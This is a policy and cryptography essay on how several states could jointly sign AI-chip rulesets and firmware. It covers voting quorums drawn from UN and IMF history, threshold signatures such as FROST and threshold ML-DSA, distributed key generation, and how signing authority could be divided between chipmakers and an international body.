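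States may also refuse to join without a veto, as the founders of the United Nations feared. The UN Security Council, which is responsible for peace and security, has 15 members with one vote each. Procedural decisions need nine votes, and all other decisions need nine votes including the concurring votes of the five permanent members, which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (United Nations, *Voting System*). When 50 governments met in San Francisco in 1945 to draft the UN Charter, H. V. Evatt of Australia tried to restrict this veto. The delegates voted him down by 20 to 10 because they feared that the conference would otherwise fail, according to New World Encyclopedia's *United Nations Security Council*.

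The next year the United States tried the opposite approach with the atomic bomb. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control nuclear production and research and inspect every country. The United States would destroy its own bombs. According to the University of Groningen's *International atom control urged*, the plan's one prime condition was that no single nation could veto inspection or enforcement. Baruch wanted punishment for cheats to be certain, and said in his speech, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Evatt sent the text of the speech home to the Australian government in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*.

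The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal within days. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported it to Washington as a proposal to ban making and using atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks. On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan outright. Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) notes that the authority would have decided by majority vote, and the United States clearly had the majority.

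The plan might have failed even if it had included a veto. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. The episode still suggests that a government that expects to lose most votes will see majority rule as rule by its rival. China might see a system of shared keys this way if it expected the EU and most of the bloc to side with the United States.

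The Security Council's vetoes are easier to live with partly because its elected members have some power of their own. A decision needs nine of the 15 votes, so any seven of the ten elected members can block it by withholding theirs. The drafters considered this balance for the first Council, which had 11 members. The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* recounts a British objection that under a simple majority the five permanent members would need only one other vote. The Americans suggested requiring seven votes as a compromise.

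The other feature is abstention, which lets a permanent member allow a resolution it dislikes to pass without voting for it. A chip that counts signatures can't distinguish an abstention from a veto, because in both cases the signature is missing. Nor can the chip safely treat a missing signature as consent, since its owner could block a signed objection from reaching it. The approvers could instead define a signed abstention, a message that adds nothing to the count but satisfies the requirement that a named state has not objected. China, for example, could then let a stricter limit pass without endorsing it.

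### What a veto costs

A veto lets the most risk-tolerant approver decide how strict the rules can be, and it also slows change. The IMF shows how much. In December 2023 its governors approved a 50% increase in every member's quota, but the increase takes effect only once members with 85% of all quotas have consented in writing, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). By 29 October 2025, 132 members had consented, including China, Russia, Japan and Germany, but they held only 72.78% of quotas. The United States was not among them. It holds 17.42%, according to Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*, so the other members could not reach 85% without it.

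Congress's failure to approve the increase was enough to hold it up, without any American official having to vote against it. In April 2026 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was still hoping for approval that year, as Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026) reported. An earlier set of quota reforms had waited more than five years for Congress, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. Governments that hold governance keys might face the same problem if their legislatures had to approve each signature.

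Meanwhile, the IMF's executive board kept moving the deadline, which it can do by a simple majority of the votes cast, much as a majority of approvers could sign a lifetime extension. In May 2026 it moved the deadline to 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). That was 35 months after the governors' vote, more than eleven times the three months for which a ruleset might be valid. The IMF could wait because it had other money to lend, including bilateral loans that most of its creditors had agreed to extend. Approvers facing a dangerous new use of AI might have no such substitute.

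Majority voting is much faster. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has a 35-member Board of Governors in which nobody has a veto. The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* gives each member one vote and requires two-thirds of the members to be present. Most decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, while the budget needs two-thirds. In September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to comply with its nuclear obligations. According to Al-Monitor (2026), 23 members voted in favour, three voted against (Russia, China and Niger) and eight abstained. Under the Security Council's rule, Russia or China could have blocked the decision alone.

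But the IAEA vote changed little by itself. Gulf News' *Move seen as symbolic as Russia, China poised to block new sanctions* reported that Russia and China were ready to use their position in the Security Council against any new sanctions. They can tolerate losing IAEA votes partly because the binding decisions are made in the Security Council, where they have a veto. A signed ruleset has no such second stage, because chips everywhere enforce the result once the votes are in. The IAEA's experience is therefore better evidence for letting a majority order an inspection or publish a finding than for letting it change the rules.

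Aarne and Petrie nonetheless see one advantage in letting a supermajority overrule a single state, since the others could stop that state from using AI to concentrate power. States might accept the risk of being overruled themselves if they were unsure enough which of them would be in a position to concentrate power. The argument is strongest before anyone has a clear lead. In 2026 American companies make the leading public models, so the United States would have little doubt that it is the state the others would most want to restrain.

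### Different quorums for different actions

No single quorum handles all of these problems well, and approvers need not choose only one. At the IMF, a simple majority can approve a loan, as the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* notes, while setting interest charges takes 70% and selling gold takes 85%. Petrie and Aarne's suggestion of a supermajority for firmware and a smaller majority for settings follows the same idea. For the four approvers, a reasonable starting point would be:

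| Action | Approvals needed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch outside the rule-checking code | Any three | Any two |
| Tighter numerical limit | US, China and one other | US or China alone, or the other two together |
| Looser limit, or any other change to the rules or the code that checks them | All four | Any one |
| Two-week licence for large training runs | Any three | Any two |

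**Security patches.** A low quorum for patches would keep one approver from blocking a fix and leaving everyone's chips open to attack. But if three of the four approvers could patch the code that checks the rules, they could use a patch to change the rules it enforces, and the fourth approver's veto over the ruleset would be worthless. The lower quorum is therefore safe only for firmware that the hardware keeps separate from that code, such as the software that manages network connections.

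This leaves the worst case unsolved, since the flaw a cheating state would most want to preserve is one in the rule-checking code. An approver that feared an unrepaired flaw more than a hostile patch might accept three signatures for repairs to this code too. It could ask for the source code in advance and for time to confirm that the compiled file matches it. This would expose a hostile patch before anyone installed it, but it would not stop three approvers from signing one.

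**Tighter rules.** A chip can't generally determine whether one set of rules is stricter than another, but it can compare two numbers. The lower quorum would therefore apply only when an update reduces a limit already in the ruleset, such as the computation allowed for one training run. This also makes it harder to aim the change at one country, although a limit can still hurt some developers more than others. The United States and China would keep the vetoes they would probably demand before joining, but neither the EU nor the bloc could block a lower limit alone. The more risk-tolerant of the two large states would still decide how strict the limit could be. Letting any three approvers lower the limit would avoid this, and would be the better rule if both large states would accept it.

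**Looser rules.** There is a good reason to make loosening a limit harder than tightening it. A limit that is too strict delays developers, but a dangerous model trained under a limit that is too loose will still exist after the approvers correct the mistake. Requiring unanimity to loosen a limit also assures each approver that the others cannot remove a protection it relied on when it joined. However, any one approver could then keep an unnecessary restriction in place, including an approver whose own chips had escaped it. To reduce this risk, each tighter limit could carry an end date, after which the old limit would return unless the approvers renewed the tighter one by the same vote required to adopt it.

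Emergency restrictions should work through operating licences, because an owner can block an order to stop but cannot forge a licence. Large training runs could require a licence that three of the four approvers must renew every two weeks. By the formula above, any two approvers could then stop those runs within two weeks by declining to sign. Ordinary use of existing models would continue.

This would also meet Baruch's demand, since a state that had broken the rules could not protect itself with a veto. The Security Council has a similar but weaker safeguard, which requires a member to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party.

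The EU and the bloc could abuse this power, however. If they trained few large models themselves, they would lose little from a pause and could threaten one to win concessions from the United States and China. Lowering the licence quorum to two would make such threats harder to carry out, because three approvers would have to agree on a pause. It would also let the United States and China together keep their training runs going over the objections of the other two.

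Whatever quorums the approvers choose, changing them should require all four signatures. Otherwise, three approvers could use a procedure with a lower quorum to abolish the requirement for unanimity, and the fourth would lose its veto without being able to block the change.

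## Signing jointly: separate signatures, threshold signatures and shared key generation

The chip can enforce the approvers' agreed quorum cryptographically in two ways. With separate signatures, as in Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, each approver signs with its own key and the chip counts the valid signatures. With a threshold signature, the approvers hold shares of one private key and can produce a signature only if enough of them cooperate. The chip checks the signature against one public key, as it would for a single signer.

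Four rival states would gain little from a threshold signature, which is much more complicated than separate signatures. It may seem suited to a treaty because the approvers would share a key.

### Splitting a secret number

Threshold signatures build on a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. A dealer chooses a straight line whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each holder a different point on the line. Any two holders can work out the line, and therefore the secret, from their points. One holder can't, because any number of lines pass through a single point.

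Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. The dealer picks a random slope, here 3:

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* (mod 11)

Holder 1 receives *f*(1) = 10. Holder 2 receives *f*(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and holder 3 receives *f*(3) = 16, which is 5. To recover the secret, holders 1 and 2 compute 2·10 − 2 = 18, which is 7. Holders 2 and 3 would compute 3·2 − 2·5 = −4, which is also 7. The multipliers depend only on which holders take part, so they can be public.

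Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, even with unlimited computing power, because for every possible secret from 0 to 10 exactly one slope gives *f*(1) = 10. For a quorum of *k*, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, so a three-of-four scheme needs a parabola instead of a line. Real schemes replace 11 with a prime number about 76 digits long.

Shamir's method protects a key in storage but not in use. If three approvers entered their shares into one machine to rebuild the key and sign version 8 of the ruleset, that machine would contain the whole key. Anyone who controlled the machine could sign other things, including a secret extension of version 7, and nobody could prove that the machine had deleted the key afterwards. A joint signing protocol must therefore produce a signature from the shares without rebuilding the key.

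### Schnorr signatures and FROST

Schnorr signatures make this fairly easy. They use points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a fixed public point *G* by a number is simple, but working back from the result to the number is impractical without a large quantum computer. The private key is a number *s*, and the public key is the point *PK* = *sG*. To sign a message *m*, the signer picks a random number *r*, called a nonce, and computes:

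*R* = *rG*

*c* = H(*R*, *PK*, *m*)

*z* = *r* + *cs*

The signature is the pair (*R*, *z*). The chip recomputes the challenge *c* and checks that *zG* = *R* + *cPK*.

The nonce hides the key, so a signer must never use the same one twice. Suppose a signer whose private key is 7 signs two messages with the nonce 4, and the challenges are 2 and 5. The first message gives *z* = 4 + 2 × 7 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11, and the second gives *z* = 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which is 6. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the nonce and leaves 1 = −3*s* modulo 11. The only solution is *s* = 7, so anyone who sees both signatures can compute the private key.

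Since *z* depends on the key only through multiplication and addition, each holder can compute part of it from their share of the key, and anyone can add up the parts. In the most obvious version, each holder contributes one nonce, but an attacker who takes part in many signing sessions at once can exploit schemes like this to forge a signature. The scheme in *FROST* (Komlo and Goldberg, 2020) blocks the known forgery attacks without limiting how many sessions can run at once. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), published as RFC 9591, gives the full specification.

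In round one, each signer *i* picks two secret nonces, *d*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ, and publishes the commitments *D*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ*G* and *E*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ*G*. In round two, a coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list *B* of commitments. Each signer checks that its own commitments are on the list and then computes:

*ρ*ᵢ = H₁(*PK*, *m*, *B*, *i*), for every signer on the list

*R* = the sum of (*D*ᵢ + *ρ*ᵢ*E*ᵢ) over all signers

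*c* = H₂(*R*, *PK*, *m*)

*z*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ + *ρ*ᵢ*e*ᵢ + *cλ*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the signer's key share and *λ*ᵢ is its multiplier from Shamir's method. The coordinator adds the *z*ᵢ to get *z* and publishes (*R*, *z*), an ordinary Schnorr signature. The binding factor *ρ*ᵢ depends on the message and everyone's commitments, so an attacker can't reuse a response from one session in another.

Holders 1 and 2 from the earlier example have shares 10 and 2 and multipliers 2 and −1. Suppose the challenge is 3, and the nonce terms *d*ᵢ + *ρ*ᵢ*e*ᵢ come to 5 for holder 1 and 1 for holder 2. Holder 1 sends 5 + 3·2·10 = 65, which is 10 modulo 11. Holder 2 sends 1 − 3·2 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11. The total is 16, which is 5 modulo 11. A single signer with the whole key, 7, and a nonce of 6 would get the same answer, since 6 + 3·7 = 27 is also 5 modulo 11, but the two holders get it without either of them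 learning the key.

The approvers would not have to trust the coordinator, which handles no secrets. Even a dishonest coordinator working with *k* − 1 signers could not forge a signature. The coordinator can also check each response, using the public key *PK*ᵢ that belongs to each share:

*z*ᵢ*G* = *D*ᵢ + *ρ*ᵢ*E*ᵢ + *cλ*ᵢ*PK*ᵢ

A state that sent a false value to sabotage a signature would therefore be identified. It could still stop the session, because FROST needs everyone who starts a session to finish it. *Aggregatable Distributed Key Generation* describes this as a tradeoff FROST makes to resist the forgery attack. If the quorum were three out of four, the others could start again without the saboteur, and an add-on protocol called ROAST handles such failures. They could not sign without it if all four were required, but a unanimity rule lets any approver block an update anyway.

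FROST also needs good random numbers. Ordinary Ed25519, a widely used Schnorr-type signature, derives its nonce from the message and a secret. If joint signers did the same, a dishonest signer could ask to sign the same message again while changing its own commitments. The challenge would change but the honest signer's nonces would not, and after a few repetitions the dishonest signer could solve for the honest signer's key share. FROST therefore draws 32 fresh random bytes for every nonce. This randomness creates a different problem if one state suspects another's signing equipment, because a device can hide messages in numbers that look random.

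Signatures from the Ed25519 version of FROST pass the usual Ed25519 check, so a chip that already performs that check needs no new code to verify them. RFC 9591, which specifies FROST, represents the consensus of an internet research group but is not a formal standard. It leaves users to decide what they are willing to sign, and recommends that each participant check the message first. Each approver would need its own trusted way to inspect the update, or its device would sign whatever the coordinator sent.

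### Creating a key that nobody has seen

FROST assumes that the holders already have their shares. If a single dealer creates them, the dealer knows the whole key at the start, which defeats the purpose for states that do not trust one another. Distributed key generation avoids this by having each participant create one part of the key and deal shares of it to the others.

Each participant *i* picks a random polynomial *f*ᵢ and sends participant *j* the value *f*ᵢ(*j*) in private. It also publishes a commitment to each coefficient, which is the coefficient multiplied by *G*. For a line *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*x*, the commitments are *A*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*G* and *B*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ*G*, and participant *j* checks the value it received with:

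*f*ᵢ(*j*)*G* = *A*ᵢ + *jB*ᵢ

If the check fails, *j* publishes a complaint. The accused must then publish a value that passes the check, or the others disqualify it and drop its polynomial. Finally, each participant adds the values it received to get its key share, and everyone adds the *A*ᵢ to get the public key.

Three participants could have created the earlier example this way, again modulo 11:

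| | Value for participant 1 | Value for participant 2 | Value for participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 picks 2 + 5*x* | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Participant 2 picks 4 + 6*x* | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Participant 3 picks 1 + 3*x* | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Total, which is the key share | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The three polynomials add up to 7 + 14*x*, which is 7 + 3*x* modulo 11. The private key is again 7, but this time nobody has calculated it.

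A participant who cheats can still influence the result. Suppose participant 3 wants a public key that ends in the binary digit 0. It waits for the others' commitments before publishing its own, then calculates the key with and without its contribution. If the key with its contribution ends in 0, it stays in. Otherwise it gets itself disqualified by sending someone a bad value and ignoring the complaint, which leaves the key without its contribution. That key ends in 0 half the time, so the participant's overall chance of success rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 3/4.

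The remedy is to hide the contributions until dropping out no longer helps. Participants first publish commitments that include an extra random term and so conceal the coefficients completely. They settle all complaints and fix the list of contributors, and only then reveal the *A*ᵢ. If a participant then refuses to reveal a value, the others reconstruct its polynomial from the values they already hold.

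Whether the bias matters depends on what the key is for. *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk, 2007) showed that the simpler protocol, devised by Torben Pedersen, is still good enough for a threshold Schnorr scheme. According to *Aggregatable Distributed Key Generation*, however, this analysis did not cover attackers who run several sessions at once. The approvers would create a key rarely, and probably in front of witnesses, so they could use the slower protocol.

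Katz proved in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation* that participants cannot create an unbiased shared key in a single round of messages, whatever they set up beforehand. Protocols that nobody can bias or block are feasible when most participants are honest, which for four approvers means at least three. Two states acting together might therefore be able to stop the key from being created, although they could do that just as easily by not taking part. Separate signatures avoid these problems because each approver creates its own key domestically.

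### Requiring the consent of particular states

A plain threshold counts holders regardless of who they are. The mathematician Gustavus Simmons worked on alternatives at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops American nuclear weapons. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) describes a hypothetical treaty under which an action requires two members of a Russian control team and two of an American one. If each team had four members and any four of the eight could authorize the action, either team could act alone. A "compartmented" scheme prevents this by setting a quota for each group, so extra members of one team cannot substitute for missing members of the other.

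Simmons's *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* (1991) lists all 20 possible approval rules for four participants, ignoring which participant has which role and assuming that an extra consent never invalidates an approval. One rule requires consent from the United States and any two of three allies, which gives the United States a veto. The list also includes the three rules suggested earlier for AI chips: any three approvers, all four, and the United States and China plus one other.

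Simmons built such a rule by breaking it into factors. Here, the United States must agree, China must agree, and either the European Union or the bloc of other states must agree. In the toy arithmetic, a dealer could write the secret 7 as 9 + 5 + 4, because 18 counts as 7. The United States would get 9, China would get 5, and the EU and the bloc would each get a copy of 4. To require two of three allies, the dealer would divide the last number among them by Shamir's method. Simmons used points, lines and planes instead of sums, but the logic is the same. Schnorr signing can use these parts too, since it needs only their sum multiplied by the challenge.

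Weighted votes are simpler. For the earlier example of ten votes and a quorum of eight, a dealer can create ten Shamir shares and give each approver one share per vote, so the United States and China get three each. Simmons objected that this makes the most powerful participants guard the most secret information, but he was thinking of people who might have to memorise it. Two extra numbers are no burden for a hardware device.

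A threshold key's rule is built into its shares, which is awkward when different actions need different quorums. The three rules for AI chips would need three shared keys, each generated separately, and the chip would need a record of which key authorizes which action. With separate signatures, the same four keys serve every rule, and a few lines of code check who has signed. The chip could also detect a signed abstention, which a threshold signature would not show.

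### Quantum-resistant signatures

Dividing a Schnorr key among several states does not protect it from a large quantum computer, which could calculate the whole private key from the public key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signatures by 2035, according to *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026). If manufacturers finished the changeover to governed chips in the early 2030s, many of those chips would still be running in 2035.

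One of NIST's replacements is ML-DSA, which relies on hard problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. It resembles Schnorr signing, but with lists of small numbers in place of *r* and *s*. The signer picks a random list *y*, multiplies it by a public matrix *A*, and hashes the leading digits of the result together with the message to get a challenge *c*. The signer then computes *z* = *y* + *cs*. Some values of *z* would reveal information about the key, so the signer starts again unless the numbers in *z* are small enough. A signature takes 3.85 to 5.1 attempts on average, depending on the security level.

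That check is the main obstacle to joint signing. In Schnorr's scheme, adding several responses gives another valid response, but in ML-DSA the total may be too large to pass verification. *Quorus* (Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues) points out that allowing larger totals would weaken the signature. The signers also have to learn whether an attempt failed without learning which numbers were too large, because researchers have shown that this information can expose the key. A direct conversion of ML-DSA to joint signing would also require the signers to compute a hash jointly on hidden data, which would take millions of arithmetic steps.

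Researchers have found ways around this only recently. Bienstock and colleagues changed the signing procedure so that signers can safely reveal the input to the hash, even when an attempt fails. The remaining steps use secure multiparty computation, which lets participants calculate a result from hidden inputs. Chips can verify the signatures with unmodified ML-DSA code. For three signers at the middle security level, each attempt takes 16 rounds of messages and 0.21 megabytes per signer, after a preparation phase of at least 81 rounds and 4.1 megabytes. At 5.1 attempts per signature, each signer would send roughly 22 megabytes, including preparation.

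The traffic is manageable, but the security assumption is a serious problem for rival states. The guarantee holds only if fewer than half of the participating signers are dishonest. With a nominal quorum of three, the scheme therefore protects against one dishonest signer but not against two working together, and adding a fourth signer does not change this.

Other designs avoid this limit by supporting only a few parties. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that also produces standard signatures, for up to six parties and with less than a megabyte of traffic per party on average. Celi and colleagues tested their code over local and wide-area networks. A closely related scheme by Borin and colleagues, which Bienstock and colleagues compare with their own, tolerates dishonesty by all but one of the signers.

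Such schemes can work for small groups partly because signers can draw their random numbers from a different distribution. According to Silence Laboratories' *Pebble*, this makes each signature about 20% smaller, so a few of them added together still fit within ML-DSA's limits. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (Kao, 2026) reports a scheme for any threshold, in which the signers instead generate the nonce jointly as Shamir shares.

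Nobody has yet settled on one of these designs. In January 2026 NIST invited teams to submit threshold schemes, and by October it had received 60 preliminary proposals in three rounds. NIST lists threshold ML-DSA proposals from the Mithril, Quorus and TALUS teams, and Mithril and TALUS say that patents may apply. Full submissions were originally due on 19 October 2026, but NIST postponed confirming the deadline until after the third round of talks. The process will lead to a report, expected around 2027, before any standard. Bienstock and colleagues warn that their code is only for research and that they have not tested whether it leaks secrets through timing or power use.

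Hash-based signatures are the more conservative quantum-resistant option, because their security depends only on a hash function. That dependence also makes it very hard for several parties to sign jointly using shares of one key. A hash scrambles its input, so hashing two shares of a secret separately and adding the results does not give the hash of the secret. Brandão and Peralta do not expect an efficient general threshold version of NIST's hash-based standards, although two teams, Haystack and TALH, have submitted proposals.

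In some hash-based signature schemes, the private key is a large set of one-time keys, and using one of them twice can let an attacker forge signatures, even when there is only one signer. A signing device for these schemes must keep a reliable record of which keys it has used, much like the counter in Aarne and Petrie's numbered signing devices.

Approvers who use separate signatures need almost none of this research, because each one signs alone using a published standard and the chip counts the signatures.

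### Does the extra size matter?

The usual advantage of a threshold signature is that it takes up the space of one signature, however many people made it. The security company Silence Laboratories lists sizes for the quantum-resistant standards, and an Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes. For a firmware image of 10 megabytes, an assumed round number, four separate signatures would add:

| Algorithm | One signature (bytes) | Four signatures (bytes) | Four signatures as a share of 10 MB |
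|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 | 256 | 0.003% |
| ML-DSA, middle level | 3,309 | 13,236 | 0.13% |
| ML-DSA, highest level | 4,627 | 18,508 | 0.19% |
| SLH-DSA (hash-based), lowest level | 7,856 | 31,424 | 0.31% |
| SLH-DSA (hash-based), highest level | 29,792 | 119,168 | 1.19% |

Even the largest option adds little more than 1%. A lifetime extension is a much shorter message, so signatures would make up most of it. A one-way link carrying a megabit per second could still deliver 119,168 bytes in about a second. At the middle level of ML-DSA, a threshold signature would save each chip 9,927 bytes per update. To produce that signature with the Quorus protocol, each of three signers would send about 2,000 times as much data as one chip saves.

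The chip must also store more public keys. At ML-DSA's lowest security level, each key is about 1.3 kilobytes, so four take about 5.2 kilobytes. If protected memory is scarce, the chip can store a 32-byte hash of the key list and receive the list itself with each update. Size isn't a good reason for four approvers to choose a threshold scheme, though it might matter if hundreds of states signed separately.

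### Accountability, algorithms and flaws

Separate signatures show who approved what. Suppose inspectors found a secret extension of version 7 in a hidden data centre. If it carried American, Chinese and EU signatures, the bloc of other states would know whom to confront, or whose keys had been stolen. A threshold signature looks the same whichever three of the four approvers made it, so each could blame the others. The signers could keep their own records of who took part, but states that had conspired would be unlikely to publish them.

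Separate signatures also let approvers sign at different times. The three approvers that signed version 8 in the earlier example could have done so on different days, in buildings with no network connection. FROST, by contrast, requires the signers to exchange messages within one session, and current threshold ML-DSA schemes can take far more exchanges. But an approver that signs early can't take its signature back. If the United States added the missing signature a year later, version 8 would become valid even if the others had changed their minds, so each signed approval should have its own expiry date.

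Approvers could also choose different algorithms. China could use SM2, its national elliptic-curve signature standard, while the United States used ML-DSA. A threshold key requires all its holders to agree on one algorithm, which might be difficult for governments that distrust each other's standards. SM2 is as vulnerable to quantum computers as other elliptic-curve schemes, so China might have to sign twice, once with SM2 and once with a quantum-resistant algorithm. Brandão and Peralta note that NIST's planned ban would still permit hybrids of this kind. But each additional algorithm adds code to the most sensitive part of the chip, and a bug in that code could let an attacker forge an approver's signature.

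With separate keys, though, such a bug would usually compromise one vote, while a flaw in a threshold protocol can compromise the entire key. The earlier Schnorr schemes that proved open to forgery had looked secure until someone considered what happens when many sessions run at once. A state that discovered a similar flaw in the approvers' protocol might be able to produce valid signatures alone, and they would not look suspicious.

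Threshold keys are better when the holders change. The holders can replace every share without changing the public key, a process called resharing, so the chips need no update. With separate signatures, replacing an approver means sending every chip a new list of public keys. For four states this is less of a drawback than it sounds, because a change in who governs the chips should be visible and require formal approval.

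### Combining the two methods

Four states should use separate signatures because they distrust one another, want a record of who signed, and would save almost nothing by combining their signatures into one. A threshold key is more useful inside a single approver, where the key holders answer to the same institution and change jobs more often than states join or leave a treaty.

Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* describes much the same arrangement for nuclear treaties. Each nation has its own control team. No nation can substitute for another, but each decides how many of its own people must agree before it consents. For AI chips, the EU could divide its governance key among five offices and require any three to sign. The chips would store one EU public key and count one EU signature. If an office closed, the EU could reshare the key without asking the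 other approvers or changing the chips. Outsiders could not tell which offices had signed, which might protect officials from pressure. A flaw in the EU's protocol would put only the EU's vote at risk.

The bloc of other states would have to choose its signing scheme more carefully. If 31 of its 60 members signed with the Quorus protocol, the protocol would be guaranteed secure against at most 15 dishonest members, far fewer than the 31 needed for a majority. The bloc could instead appoint a council of up to six members, which is small enough to use the scheme by Celi and colleagues.

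The EU and the bloc could each begin before these schemes mature, using an ordinary ML-DSA key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without releasing the key. Each could later divide its key among several holders, and the chips would accept the resulting signatures without any change. But the whole key would once have existed in one place, so an approver that feared a copy had survived would need its holders to generate a new key jointly, and would have to ask the other approvers to add it to the chips' list.

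## Dividing signing authority between chipmakers and an international body

No AI chip on sale today would recognise the four approvers' signatures, even if they agreed on a quorum and a signature scheme. A chip accepts firmware signed by the company that designed it, such as Nvidia. That company permanently stores the public half of its root signing key, or a hash of it, in the chip at manufacture, and every other key the chip trusts for firmware derives its authority from the root key. The company also writes the firmware and decides when to issue a patch.

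The chipmaker has to keep some part in the update process rather than simply hand the root key to an international body. The body's staff would not know the code well enough to repair it, and a bad update could damage chips worldwide. There are four main ways to arrange the chipmaker's role.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who can add a rule | Who can fix an urgent flaw | Who can insert hidden code | Who can stop all updates |
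|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker signs alone, on the body's instructions | Chipmaker | Chipmaker | Chipmaker | Chipmaker |
| Chipmaker and body must both sign | Both together | Both together | Chipmaker, if the body's reviewers miss it | Either |
| Chipmaker signs firmware, body signs the ruleset | Body, or the chipmaker through the firmware | Chipmaker | Chipmaker | Neither alone, but each can stop its own kind |
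| Body holds the root key and delegates to the chipmaker | Body | Chipmaker, while its permission lasts | Chipmaker in the firmware it may sign, body anywhere | Body |

If the chipmaker signs alone, nothing in the chip enforces the treaty. The chip would accept a signed update whether the approvers or the chipmaker's own government ordered it. But this arrangement needs no new hardware, and Petrie and Aarne consider firmware and software changes the fastest to deploy. Any agreement reached in a hurry would probably start with it.

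Requiring both signatures prevents the chipmaker from changing the rules alone and the body from forcing through code that the chipmaker thinks is unsafe. It also gives the chipmaker's home government a veto, even if the body's voting rules don't grant one. If a patch needs any three of four approvers and the United States loses the vote three to one, it could still block the patch by ordering Nvidia not to sign.

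Under delegation, the body signs a certificate that names the chipmaker's key, the parts of the firmware it may sign for, and an end date. The chip checks the certificate, then the chipmaker's signature. The chipmaker can still release patches at the usual speed, and the body can end the chipmaker's authority by letting the certificate lapse. A lapse would not remove bad code already on the chips, so the body would also need operating licences that set a minimum firmware version. The body could in principle appoint another company to write the firmware, but only if it had the source code and design documents. The chipmaker has the most to fear here, since a quorum of governments could sign firmware that spied on its customers.

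### Why a ruleset key is worth little by itself

Letting the chipmaker sign firmware while the body signs the ruleset looks like a natural division of labour, with engineering on one side and policy on the other. But a ruleset is only a file of data, and its effect depends on the code that reads it. Suppose version 8 of the ruleset limits a training run to 10²⁶ operations, and the firmware contains this line:

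*stop if operations counted > limit*

The chipmaker could sign new firmware in which the line reads:

*stop if operations counted > 10 × limit*

The ruleset would still have all four approvers' signatures, and the chip would accurately report that it had version 8 installed. The chipmaker could also limit the change to certain serial numbers, so that chips bought for inspection behaved correctly.

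The other approvers might notice that the firmware's hash had changed, but only if code that the chipmaker could not alter had measured the firmware. They could not tell from the hash alone what the new firmware did, so they would still need to see the source code.

A better division requires both the chipmaker and the international body to sign the code that checks the rules, and lets the chipmaker sign the rest alone. The hardware must then keep the two kinds of code separate. In the "Interlock" design that Petrie and Aarne favour, the guarantee processor, perhaps inside the network controller, can check the accelerator's data without trusting the accelerator's internal operation. The chipmaker could keep its key for the accelerator, while the guarantee processor would accept only jointly signed code.

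The chipmaker's firmware could still undermine this separation. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the Interlock could count operations from the accelerator's performance counters, the code it runs or its power use. Ansari points out that today's counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. If the guarantee processor relied on counters that the chipmaker's firmware could alter, the chipmaker could reduce the reported total to a tenth of the real one. An agreement therefore has to cover the source of every number the rules use, as well as the code that compares those numbers.

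### Caliptra's two signatures

A chip that answers to two authorities is not a new idea. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched Caliptra in 2022 as an open design for a root of trust, the small block of hardware that starts first and checks everything after it. Ansari notes that the flexHEG researchers recommend Caliptra or a similar open design, OpenTitan, as a basis for the guarantee processor. Caliptra distinguishes the vendor, which makes the chip, from the owner, typically a cloud company, which may not want firmware that it has not approved. With owner control switched on, a cold start goes as follows:

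1. The processor runs code from read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. This code reads a hash of the vendor's public keys and a hash of the owner's, both stored in the chip's fuses.
2. The firmware package arrives with the public keys themselves. The boot code hashes them, compares the results with the fuses, and rejects a vendor key that has been revoked.
3. It checks the vendor's signature and the owner's signature on the package's header.
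4. The header contains a hash of the table of contents, which lists a hash for each piece of firmware. The boot code recomputes all of these, so the two signatures protect every byte.
5. It compares the firmware's security version with the lowest one that the fuses permit.
6. It records what it has loaded, derives from that record the keys the chip will use to sign reports about itself, and starts the firmware.

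The firmware does not run if any check fails, so the vendor cannot update this chip component alone. Nvidia and its competitors have already helped design such a component because large customers wanted one.

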